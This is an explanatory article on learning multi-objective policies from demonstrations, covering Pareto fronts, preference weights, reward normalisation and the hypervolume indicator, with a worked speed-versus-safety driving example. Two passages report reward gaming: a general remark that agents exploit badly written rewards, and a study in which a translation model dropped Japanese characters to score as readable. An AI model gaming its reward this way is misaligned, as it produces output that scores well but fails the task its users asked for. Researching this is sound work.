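# Learning policies for trade-offs between several objectives from demonstrations, and who sets the preference weights

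## Imitation, several objectives and the Pareto front

Multi-objective imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of people or programs that ranked several goals differently. For example, one drone pilot may fly for speed while another saves the battery. The learner must produce either a set of policies, each a good compromise between the goals, or a single policy that a user can adjust to the compromise they want. The field draws on two older ones: imitation learning, for methods of copying behaviour, and the study of decisions with several objectives, for an account of what a good compromise is when no outcome is best in every respect.

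### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model a task that unfolds over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. For a self-driving car, the state might include the positions and speeds of the car and nearby vehicles, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it can be deterministic (one action for each state) or stochastic (probabilities over several actions).

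Each step also brings a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually discounted so that a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. Because chance affects any single run, policies are ranked by their expected return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and the agent finds a policy with a high expected return by trial and error.

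Writing that function can be the hard part. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that people often find it easier or safer to demonstrate a behaviour than to encode it as a reward, and that an agent may exploit a badly written reward in ways nobody wanted. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use "demonstration" for a record of the states the demonstrator met and the action taken in each. If the record holds only the states, they speak of observations, and the learner must also infer the actions. The demonstrator, or expert, may be a human or a program, such as a slow planner whose choices a fast neural network then reproduces.

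### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Behavioural cloning trains a policy π to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. It uses no reward. When the learned policy acts on its own, a small error can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes further errors. This problem is usually called covariate shift. One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act and has the expert label the states it reaches. In the classical analysis, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss of return the same grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with the logarithmic loss reduces this to linear growth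 if the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert randomises, the number can still grow quadratically.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the expert's recorded behaviour would be optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the formulation to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its advantage over copying the expert's actions with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert's right turn at one junction has no action to copy at a junction the expert never passed, whereas one that infers the reward may infer that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs and look for such roads anywhere. However, the recorded behaviour does not determine a unique reward.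 A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial rewards fit the record equally well. Each algorithm therefore adds a rule for selecting a reward, such as choosing the one under which the expert outperforms all alternatives by the widest margin.

A common version of inverse reinforcement learning already comes close to having several objectives, because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ might record the speed limit and the number of stop signs. The expected return is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If a policy's μ lies within a distance ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most one, so the learner can do nearly as well as the expert without finding the true w. But this argument assumes a single expert. Several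 experts with different weights give the learner several targets, and the argument does not establish which mixtures of them are worth having.

### Several objectives at once

To describe such cases, researchers replace the single reward with a list. A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same ingredients as before (states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states), except that its reward function returns a vector r(s,a) with one entry for each of d objectives. The expected return becomes a vector too:

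J(π) = (J₁(π), …, J_d(π)), where Jᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ)].

The return vector lists the expected discounted total that the policy earns on each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that policies can no longer always be ranked once a vector replaces a single number. If one policy's vector is higher than another's on the first objective but lower on the second, we cannot tell from the vectors alone which policy is better.

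Some comparisons survive. Policy π dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) for all i, and Jⱼ(π) > Jⱼ(π′) for some j.

A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front. (Many papers also call the set of policies itself the Pareto front.) In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain that dominated policies can be discarded because anyone who prefers more of each objective, other things being equal, will rank the dominating policy higher, whatever their priorities. Discarding them therefore favours neither the hurried driver nor the careful one, but any choice among the remaining policies favours some priorities over others.

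Five invented driving policies show the definitions at work. Their scores are expected returns, and higher is better on both objectives.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | none |
| B | 8 | 6 | none |
| C | 4 | 8 | none |
| D | 1 | 10 | none |
| E | 6 | 5 | B |

B dominates E because it is better on both speed (8 to 6) and safety (6 to 5). From A to D, speed falls at every step (10, 8, 4, 1) and safety rises (1, 6, 8, 10), so none of these four dominates another. E does not dominate any of them either, since it is slower than A and B and less safe than C and D. The Pareto front is therefore (10, 1), (8, 6), (4, 8) and (1, 10). A cautious owner choosing only between A and E might well take E, which is much safer, but there is no reason to take E when B is available.

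The trade-off between speed and safety changes along the front. Moving from A to B gives up 2 points of speed for 5 points of safety, while moving from B to C gives up 4 points of speed for only 2 points of safety.

The example assumes that these five policies are the only ones allowed and that nobody may mix them. If an operator could toss a fair coin before each trip to choose between B and D, the average result would be (4.5, 8). This equals C on safety and is better on speed, so C would no longer be on the front. Roijers and colleagues show that this happens in general to policies in C's position once mixtures are allowed. Switching between actions over time can have the same effect. In an example they adapt from the mathematician D. J. White, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third when γ exceeds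 0.5. Ruling out mixtures is sometimes realistic, though. Roijers and colleagues note that it may be inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by flipping a coin.

### What the learner sees and what it must produce

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, formalise the imitation problem with L experts, each following a Pareto-optimal policy. The learner receives N_ℓ state–action pairs from expert ℓ, with states appearing in proportion to how often the expert visits them (with later visits discounted). The learner does not know the transition probabilities, the starting distribution or the reward vector. It must output a set of policies that lie on the front up to a tolerance ε, meaning that no policy improves on any of them by at least ε on every objective and by more than ε on at least one. In the driving example, E fails this test at ε =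 1 because B improves on it by 1 in safety and by 2 on the other objective. E passes at ε = 1.5 because the safety gain is smaller than ε.

A simple way to solve the problem as stated is to clone each expert separately from that expert's own data. The clones approach the Pareto front as the data grow, but each dataset must be large enough to cover the task on its own. Training one clone on all the records pooled together seems to need less data, but it can miss the front even with unlimited data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also study a harder variant in which the records are unlabeled, so the learner must first work out which expert produced each one.

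A more ambitious version of the task is to learn policies for trade-offs that nobody demonstrated. If only A and D left records, cloning each separately returns only A and D, and a user who would have liked B has no policy to use. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, address this shortage because it may be impractical to collect demonstrations for every possible preference between the objectives. They take two datasets without rewards, say from a driver who favours speed and one who favours energy efficiency, and require the learner to produce policies for the preferences in between. They then compress the resulting set into one weight-conditioned policy, π(a|s,w), which receives the state s and preference weights w and changes its behaviour when the user changes w. The weights are non-negative numbers that usually sum to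 one and state how much each objective counts.

Demonstrations record the behaviour needed to recover the experts' policies, but filling the gaps between those policies requires an assumption that relates them to undemonstrated ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a common assumption, that all experts respond to the same features φ(s,a) of the same environment and differ only in their private weights. This is convenient, but it is a strong assumption for human data. A driver who brakes late may care more about speed or may have been looking elsewhere, and under this assumption both would appear as a difference in priorities.

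### The same problem with rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has the same goal, a set of Pareto-optimal policies or one adjustable policy, but learns from a far more informative signal. In its standard form, as *LEMUR* (2026) describes it, the environment gives the agent a known reward vector. In a self-driving example from *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, a car approaches a speed bump, and the objectives are speed, cost saving and comfort. Braking earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1). An agent that receives these numbers after every action can estimate the return vector of any policy it tries, detect when one policy dominates another, and keep searching between A and D until it finds B. An imitation learner that watches a human drive over the same bump learns only that the driver braked, not whether the reason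 was comfort or cost saving.

Learning from rewards requires somebody to write a function for every objective, and the agent has to try actions, including bad ones. Wind farm operators, for example, weigh power output against wear on the turbines. Hayes and colleagues report that the link between control actions, mechanical loads and future costs is still an open problem, so a trustworthy reward for wear is hard to write. Gammelli and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where a good simulator makes trial and error easy. *LEMUR* takes an intermediate approach, learning a reward vector from the stated preferences of several teachers and then running multi-objective reinforcement learning on it.

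When demonstrations come without rewards, a method has to rely mostly on the assumption that each expert is Pareto-optimal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation, by design, does not generally aim to outperform the expert. If a demonstrator drives like E, a perfect clone scores (6, 5), and the demonstrations contain no evidence that B exists. Inverse reinforcement learning on these two objectives does not solve this problem. B scores higher than E under any non-negative weights except all zeros, so no meaningful weights make E's driving optimal. To explain that driving, a method must either attribute it to error or find a reward for something other than speed and safety.

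For the same reason, an imitation learner cannot check its own results against the front. Researchers make this comparison in test environments where the true reward vectors are available to them but not to the learner. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues measure how far each learned policy falls from the true front. Kim and colleagues score whole sets of policies using measures that include hypervolume, the area or volume that a set's return vectors cover.

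## What a preference weight means

Once a method has produced several Pareto-optimal policies, somebody has to choose between them, usually by setting preference weights. Linear scalarisation multiplies each entry of a return vector by its weight and adds the results, so a policy's score is w·J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + w_dJ_d(π). Roijers and colleagues define each weight as the amount one unit of return on that objective contributes to the score.

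With two objectives, one number is enough to specify both weights. If speed has weight w, safety has weight 1 − w, and the scores of the five driving policies are linear functions of w: 1 + 9w for A, 6 + 2w for B, 8 − 4w for C, 10 − 9w for D and 5 + w for E.

| Weight on speed | A | B | C | D | E | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 6.40 | 7.20 | 8.20 | 5.20 | D |
| 0.35 | 4.15 | 6.70 | 6.60 | 6.85 | 5.35 | D |
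| 0.38 | 4.42 | 6.76 | 6.48 | 6.58 | 5.38 | B |
| 0.70 | 7.30 | 7.40 | 5.20 | 3.70 | 5.70 | B |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 3.25 | 5.75 | A |

The best policy changes where the two highest lines cross. D and B tie when 10 − 9w = 6 + 2w, which gives w = 4/11, or about 0.36. B and A tie at w = 5/7, or about 0.71. D is best when w is below 4/11, B is best between 4/11 and 5/7, and A is best above 5/7.

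No weight makes C the best policy, even though C is Pareto-optimal. C beats D only when w is above 0.4 and beats B only when w is below 1/3, and no weight satisfies both conditions. C, at (4, 8), sits in a dent in the front, slightly below the straight line from D to B, which passes through (4, 8.29). *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes the weights as a direction and the best policy as the one whose return vector extends furthest along it. Because C is in a dent, another policy's return vector extends further whatever the direction.

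A convex coverage set contains at least one highest-scoring policy for every choice of linear weights. Here it consists of A, B and D. A method that searches by varying linear weights can find at most these three, however many weights it tries. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) confirms the problem in an environment whose front has dents, where a learner with 11 weight settings failed to approximate the front. Pareto Q-learning, which compares return vectors by dominance instead of by a single score, found most of the solutions.

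An imitation method that assumes every expert maximises a weighted sum of speed and safety cannot explain an owner who drives like C or one who drives like E. E is worse than B on both objectives, but an owner who chooses C may have preferences that a weighted sum cannot express.

### Small changes and large jumps

Raising the weight on speed from 0.35 to 0.38 replaces D with B, which takes speed from 1 to 8 and safety from 10 to 6, but raising it further to 0.70 has no effect. Hayes and colleagues warn engineers that they cannot double a power plant's average output simply by doubling the weight on output. In the driving example, doubling the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies speed by eight. The jumps are smaller when the front bulges outwards and has many closely spaced policies, but a user moving a slider cannot know whether it does without seeing it.

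Evenly spaced weights can also miss policies. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried 101 evenly spaced weights on Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark with ten treasures in which an agent trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. They obtained policies for eight of the treasures and expected a better choice of weights to yield policies for the other two.

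The same steps limit what we can infer about weights from behaviour. An owner who chooses B could have any weight between 0.36 and 0.71, and even a perfect record of the choice would not narrow that range.

### Exchange rates between units

The ratio w/(1 − w) is the exchange rate between speed and safety. At w = 0.6, one point of speed is worth 1.5 points of safety. Moving from B to A gains 2 points of speed and loses 5 points of safety, or 2.5 points of safety for each point of speed, so the move is worthwhile only when the ratio exceeds 2.5. The ratio equals 2.5 at w = 5/7, the switching weight found above.

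Market prices sometimes set the exchange rate between objectives. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, and the weights are (rescaled) prices per kilo, so the weighted sum is proportional to the value of everything mined. Speed and safety have no market price, so a designer who sets w = 0.6 is choosing the exchange rate between them.

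The exchange rate also depends on the units. Suppose an engineer measures speed in units half as large, so that every speed score doubles. A becomes (20, 1) and B becomes (16, 6). At w = 0.6, B used to beat A by 7.2 to 6.4, but now A beats B by 12.4 to 12, even though the car, the roads and the owner's wishes are the same. To restore the old exchange rate, the engineer would have to lower the weight on speed to 3/7, or about 0.43.

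Equal weights have the same problem. With equal weights, B scores higher on the original scores, but if the speed scores triple, A scores higher, by 15.5 to 15. Setting both weights to 0.5 treats one unit of speed as worth one unit of safety, which is neutral only if there is a reason to regard those units as equivalent.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues showed the effect in a world with three actions and two objectives. With equal weights, their learner chose a compromise action. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, it chose the best action for that objective, even when the second objective had a weight of 0.9. They found a similar effect in a simulated humanoid that had to run fast while saving energy. After they made the energy penalty ten times larger, the policies trained with linear weights no longer ran well.

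### What normalisation assumes

A common fix is to rescale the objectives before applying the weights. This removes the dependence on units, but each way of rescaling sets its own exchange rate between the objectives.

One method divides each objective by its range, the difference between the best and worst scores on the Pareto front. Equal weights then mean that going from worst to best on speed is worth as much as going from worst to best on safety. The result depends on which policies are available. On the driving front both ranges are 9 (from 1 to 10), and equal weights select B by a clear margin. If a regulator bans A, which nobody was going to choose, the range of speed falls to 7 and that of safety to 4, and B ties with D.

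Another method divides each reward by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. When the score is a plain sum of rewards, the reward that varies most has the most influence on training. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives correlations with the training signal of about 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes both correlations about 0.71.

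Ichihara and colleagues saw this difference when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. With the plain sum, the model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It eventually stopped writing Japanese characters, because text without difficult Japanese words counted as readable. With normalised rewards, it scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the normalised-reward translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons, and the plain-sum translations in 35.6%.

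Equal influence was a sensible aim there, but the method assumes that the spread of a reward is unrelated to its importance. If all the sampled answers are almost equally safe, dividing by the small spread makes trivial differences in safety count as much as large differences in usefulness. The spread also changes as the model learns, which changes the exchange rate between the rewards.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately for another reason, which is to preserve information. Suppose one of two answers beats the other by one point on a single reward. Normalising the sum of the rewards gives the answers signals of 0.71 and −0.71, and it gives the same signals if the better answer wins by a point on each of two rewards. Normalising each reward separately doubles the signals to 1.41 and −1.41 when the answer wins on both. Other methods scale rewards differently. *MORAL* (2022), for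 example, divides each learned reward by the size of its own expert's return.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit how far each objective may shift the policy's action probabilities in one update, instead of putting weights on rewards. A larger limit gives the objective more influence. Multiplying a reward by 20 has no effect, because the algorithm rescales the reward to fit the limit. However, these limits do not translate directly into linear weights, so a user cannot tell from them how much safety the policy would give up for a point of speed.

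### Preferences that are not weighted sums

A utility function u turns a return vector into a single number. It need not be linear, and some ordinary preferences require a nonlinear one. An owner may want the fastest policy with a safety score of at least 7. Only C and D qualify, and C is faster, so this owner wants C, the one Pareto-optimal policy that no linear weights select. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case in their mining example. The owner prefers a site that yields some of both minerals because having both serves clients with different interests, but the site yields too little in total to be best at any mineral prices.

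Fairness between objectives is another reason. Deschamps and colleagues consider a delivery company that must keep both of its large clients, and score its policy by the smaller of the two clients' deliveries. Lorenz optimality is more permissive and assumes only that a smaller gap between objectives is better when their total stays the same. To apply it, we sort each policy's scores from lowest to highest, replace the second with the sum of both, and compare the results by dominance. B becomes (6, 14), which dominates the other results: (4, 12) for C, (5, 11) for E, and (1, 11) for both A and D.

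This kind of fairness also depends on units. If the speed scores double, B becomes (6, 22) and C becomes (8, 16), so neither dominates the other. The comparison makes most sense when the objectives are on a common scale. Hayes and colleagues introduce it for the case where each objective is the utility of a different agent.

The Tchebycheff function is more general. It multiplies a policy's shortfall from an ideal point on each objective by that objective's weight, then scores the policy by the largest result, plus a very small term that breaks ties. Lower scores are better. With (10, 10) as the ideal point, C's shortfalls are 6 and 2. At a weight of 0.25 on speed, both weighted shortfalls are 1.5. The largest weighted shortfall is 2.25 for D and 3 for B, so C is best. Roijers and colleagues report a proof that every Pareto-optimal policy is best under this function for some weights.

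In practice, results are mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version was the most robust of several functions on fronts with deep dents, but it needs an ideal point, which a learner has to estimate as it learns. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, the ordinary version and linear weights both found fewer solutions than Pareto Q-learning and left large gaps in the front.

Non-linear utilities also make learning harder. With linear weights, weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as weighting the totals, so a program can combine the rewards at every step and use any standard algorithm. With a non-linear utility, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which utility is the smaller of two totals and the last action earns either (4, 4) or (0, 5). An agent that has collected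 (3, 3) should take (4, 4), which makes the smaller total 7 instead of 3. An agent in the same state that has collected (5, 0) should take (0, 5), which makes the smaller total 5 instead of 4. A clone that is given only the current state could not reproduce an expert who chooses this way.

### The average trip and the single trip

Linear weights have a justification beyond convenience. Roijers and colleagues explain that if an operator may choose between policies at random and cares only about average results, the convex coverage set is enough for any utility function that never falls when a score rises. Mixing policies fills the dents in the front, as the coin toss between B and D did at C. The owner who wants a safety score of at least 7 could use B on three trips out of four and D on the fourth. The average is (6.25, 7), which meets the requirement and is faster than C, so an owner who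 cares only about averages loses nothing when linear weights miss C.

But if the scores in the table describe every trip and not just the average, three out of four trips have a safety score of 6. Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on whether we apply the utility function before or after averaging. Under scalarised expected returns, we average the return vectors and then compute the utility, u(E[G]), where G is the return vector of a single run. Under expected scalarised returns, we compute the utility of each run and then average, E[u(G)]. Linear utility functions give the same answer either way, but non-linear ones may not. If a trip with a safety score below 7 is unacceptable, the mixture fails and C is the best choice.

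Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the same point about medicine, where each patient cares about their own cure and side effects rather than the average over all patients.

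Mixtures do little to justify linear weights in such cases. In the delivery example of Deschamps and colleagues, a truck that picks one client at random for each episode is fair on average, but in every episode the other client gets nothing and may end the contract. Hayes and colleagues reject any policy that has some chance of draining a reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes are. Deschamps and colleagues also cite a finding that when a policy randomises at every step, it is infeasible in practice to find the probabilities that produce a particular return vector.

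Utility can also apply at every step. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares all three possibilities in an invented workplace where three employees share three toxic tasks for 30 days. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by (1 − the employee's skill), plus noise. The most toxic task gives the most skilled employee an average daily dose of 17.5 and the least skilled employee 56. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

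Each criterion led to a different schedule. When Mertens and colleagues applied utility to each month's total, the learner rotated the employees and kept everyone near the monthly threshold, though some daily doses were too high. Applying utility to each day's dose favoured leaving employees on the tasks that matched their skills, which means a monthly dose of about 525 for the most skilled employee. Applying it to the long-run average protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the third.

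They then multiplied the three utilities together so that every timescale would count, and the learner gave the least skilled employee the most toxic task even more often. They take this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. The experiment is a small illustration, with three training runs per method, but it shows that a non-linear utility does not guarantee fairness. Each utility added up the employees' individual scores, so the learner could trade one employee's health for that of the other two.

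## How hypervolume scores a set of policies

Preference weights pick one policy from a set, but researchers also need to judge the sets. Suppose one imitation learner returns policies A, B and D from the driving example, and another returns B, C and D. The first set includes the fastest policy, A, and the second includes C, the compromise in the dent of the front. Neither set dominates the other, so researchers need another rule to rank them. Hypervolume is one of the most widely used. With two objectives, it is the area between a set's return vectors and a reference point, a poor outcome that the researcher chooses in advance.

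### Computing the area

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define the hypervolume of a set S as the size of the region that lies between the reference point r and at least one member of S. For scores where higher is better, this is

H(S) = area of { z : r ≤ z ≤ J(π) for some policy π in S },

where ≤ must hold on every objective. Each policy covers a rectangle with one corner at r and the opposite corner at its return vector. H(S) is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once.

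For policies A to D and a reference point of (0, 0), we can add up the area in horizontal strips. A reaches furthest between safety scores of 0 and 1, so that strip has an area of 10 × 1 = 10. B reaches furthest between 1 and 6 (8 × 5 = 40), C between 6 and 8 (4 × 2 = 8), and D between 8 and 10 (1 × 2 = 2). The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 60.

A policy's contribution is the area that disappears when we remove it, so it depends on the other policies in the set. A contributes 2, B 20, C 6 and D 2. These add up to 30, half the total area, because the rest lies under two or more policies. The dominated policy E contributes nothing because B covers its whole rectangle, but adding E reduces B's contribution from 20 to 12, since E would still cover part of the area if B were removed.

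### Moving the reference point

The next table shows each policy's contribution, measured from three reference points, and the scores of the full set and the two learners' sets, ABD and BCD.

| Reference point | A | B | C | D | All four | ABD | BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 41 | 35 | 41 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 60 | 54 | 58 |
| (−10, −10) | 22 | 20 | 6 | 22 | 360 | 354 | 338 |

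B and C each have neighbours on both sides, and these neighbours fix the size of the area that only B or only C covers. A and D are at the ends of the front, so their areas extend to the reference point. The strip that only A covers is 2 wide, and its height is the distance from the reference point up to a safety score of 1. When the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −10), the height grows from 1 to 11 and A's contribution grows from 2 to 22. A and D then each contribute more than B.

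The reference point therefore determines how much the extreme policies count and, in this example, which learner scores higher. BCD scores higher from (0, 0) and ABD scores higher from (−10, −10), although the policies don't change. From (1, 1), which combines the worst speed and the worst safety on the front, A and D add nothing to the hypervolume.

### Why researchers use it

Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced the measure in the 1990s as the "size of the space covered". Its main advantage is that it never contradicts dominance. If every policy in one set has an equal or better counterpart in a second set, but not vice versa, the second set has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is poor enough for the difference to fall inside the measured region. Adding a non-dominated policy inside that region therefore raises the score, and no set can score higher than the full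 Pareto front. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, only hypervolume and its variants have this strict property.

A larger hypervolume does not guarantee that one set dominates another. With (0, 0) as the reference point, B alone scores 48, while A, C and D together score 40. But an owner who cares only about speed, or only about safety, would be better off with A, C and D.

Hypervolume also ranks sets of policies the same way after a change of units, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. Doubling every speed score, along with the reference point's speed coordinate, makes each rectangle twice as wide, so every total and every contribution doubles and the ranking stays the same. With a weighted sum, a change of units can change the ranking, which is why doubling the speed scores made A overtake B at a weight of 0.6. If the speed scores are doubled but the reference point stays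 at (−10, −10), A contributes 44, B 40 and D 24, so D no longer contributes as much as A. Hypervolume's ranking is preserved only under rescaling. Replacing a score with its logarithm changes the relative sizes of the areas, which can change the ranking.

The main drawback that Guerreiro and colleagues see is that hypervolume can take a long time to compute. With three objectives, a program can cut the volume into slices and compute an area for each, and with four it has to compute a volume for each slice. Each added objective typically multiplies the running time by the number of policies, so by about 100 for a set of 100 policies. For an arbitrary number of objectives, the exact calculation belongs to a class of counting problems (#P-hard) for which they expect no efficient algorithm, though approximations exist. The calculation is fast with two or three objectives, and much of the work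 on learning from demonstrations still uses only that many. For example, the benchmark in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) contains five simulated robots with two objectives each and one with three.

### Where the highest-scoring policies lie

When a set can hold only a few policies, maximising hypervolume determines which ones to keep, and the choice depends on the reference point. Suppose the car can store two policies. With the reference point at (0, 0), the highest-scoring pair is the two compromises, B and C, with 56. At (−10, −10) it is B and D, with 332, and at (−20, −20) it is the two extremes, A and D, with 819.

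Researchers disagreed for years about which parts of a front hypervolume favours. Zitzler and Thiele thought it might favour convex regions over concave ones, others saw a bias towards the boundary, and others observed that the points seemed well distributed. Auger, Bader and colleagues, who collect these views in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, settled much of the disagreement for smooth fronts with two objectives.

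They describe the front as a curve y = f(x), where x is the score on one objective and y the best attainable score on the other, and number the chosen points from left to right. If a set maximises hypervolume, each point xᵢ that is not at an end of the front satisfies

f′(xᵢ)(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₋₁).

This means that sliding the point slightly along the front gains as much area on one side as it loses on the other. The points must be equally spaced on a straight front, where f′ is constant, but not on a curved one. As the number of points grows, their density along the x-axis becomes proportional to √(−f′(x)), so it depends only on the slope. One standard test problem has the front y = 1 − x², with both scores to be minimised. With this density, 12.5% of the points fall in the first quarter of the x-axis, where the front is nearly flat, and 35% in the last quarter, where it is steep.

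The chosen policies are densest, per unit of length along the front, where the front slopes at 45 degrees. Where gaining one point on one objective means losing four on the other, the density is about 69% of that maximum. Auger and colleagues connect this with "knee points", the bends in a front that decision makers are thought to find interesting. Changing an objective's units changes where the front slopes at 45 degrees, but not which policies are chosen, because the lengths along the front change together with the slopes.

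The same analysis shows that no reference point guarantees the extreme policies on every front. At each end of a front, one objective is at its best and the other at its worst. Suppose that, as we approach the end where the first objective is best, the gain in the second for each unit of the first given up grows without limit. A finite set of policies that maximises hypervolume then never includes the policy at that end, because moving the last point slightly inwards always increases the area. On many other fronts, a distant enough reference point does secure the extremes, but the distance needed varies. Auger and colleagues give two test problems whose scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On a front shaped like a quarter circle, a reference coordinate of about 1.18 secures an extreme policy. On the front y = 1 − √x, securing the right-hand extreme requires a coordinate of 3, and no reference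 point secures the left-hand extreme.

Designers who want a different emphasis can set it explicitly with the weighted hypervolume that Auger and colleagues study, which counts some outcomes inside the region more than others. The density of the chosen points grows with the square root of the weight, so quadrupling the weight along one stretch of the front only doubles the density there relative to the rest.

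*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) proves that on some fronts, maximising hypervolume also gives the best approximation ratio, which measures the factor by which a small set falls short of the whole front. The choice of reference point affects this result as well. Much less is known about three or more objectives. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021), for example, covers only fronts made of lines and planes.

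### Advice on choosing a reference point

The usual advice is to choose a reference point slightly worse than the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each objective found on the Pareto front. In the driving example, the nadir point is (1, 1). There is no agreed standard for how much worse the reference point should be. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, found that different papers using one standard test problem had placed it 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% beyond the nadir point, and that one had used the nadir point itself.

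They propose a rule for sets of μ policies and two objectives. After rescaling the front so that the best score on each objective is 0 and the worst is 1, set both coordinates of the reference point to

r = 1 + 1/(μ − 1).

On a straight front with evenly spaced policies, every policy contributes equally at this value. A closer reference point gives the two end policies too little influence, and a more distant one gives them too much. For sets of three policies, such as ABD and BCD, the rule places the point half a range beyond the nadir, at (−3.5, −3.5) on the driving scores. ABD then scores 136.25 and BCD 133.25. The driving front is neither straight nor evenly spaced, so the rule's justification applies only loosely.

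The choice of reference point matters more with many objectives. Ishibuchi and colleagues examined 1,001 evenly spread solutions to a problem with five objectives, in which each extreme solution is the best on one objective and the worst on the other four. All 1,001 contribute equally to the hypervolume when the reference point is 10% beyond the nadir, as their general rule recommends for this case. When it is 50% beyond, each extreme solution contributes 625 times as much as a solution in the interior. A solution's contribution is the product of five lengths, and moving the reference point from 10% to 50% makes four of them five times as long for an extreme solution (5⁴ = 625).

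The choice of reference point can change which solutions an optimisation program finds. On a three-objective problem of the same shape, Ishibuchi and colleagues had a program search for the 50 solutions with the greatest hypervolume. When the reference point was the nadir point, all 50 were in the interior of the front. When its coordinates were ten times those of the nadir point, all but one or so were on the edges. The choice of reference point made little difference on a front of a different shape, where extreme solutions are poor on only one objective.

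The rule is meant to be fair to the algorithms being compared, and it rests on a judgement that an evenly spread set is good and that all its members should matter equally. *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* notes that with some reference points, uneven sets have a higher hypervolume than more uniform ones. Whether that is a fault depends on whether users' preferences are also evenly spread.

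### The preferences built into the area

Hypervolume is equivalent to an average over many users with a particular kind of preference, so it isn't neutral even though it has no preference weights. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) places it in a family of measures calculated by taking many ways of turning a return vector into a single number, finding the score of the best policy in the set under each, and averaging those scores.

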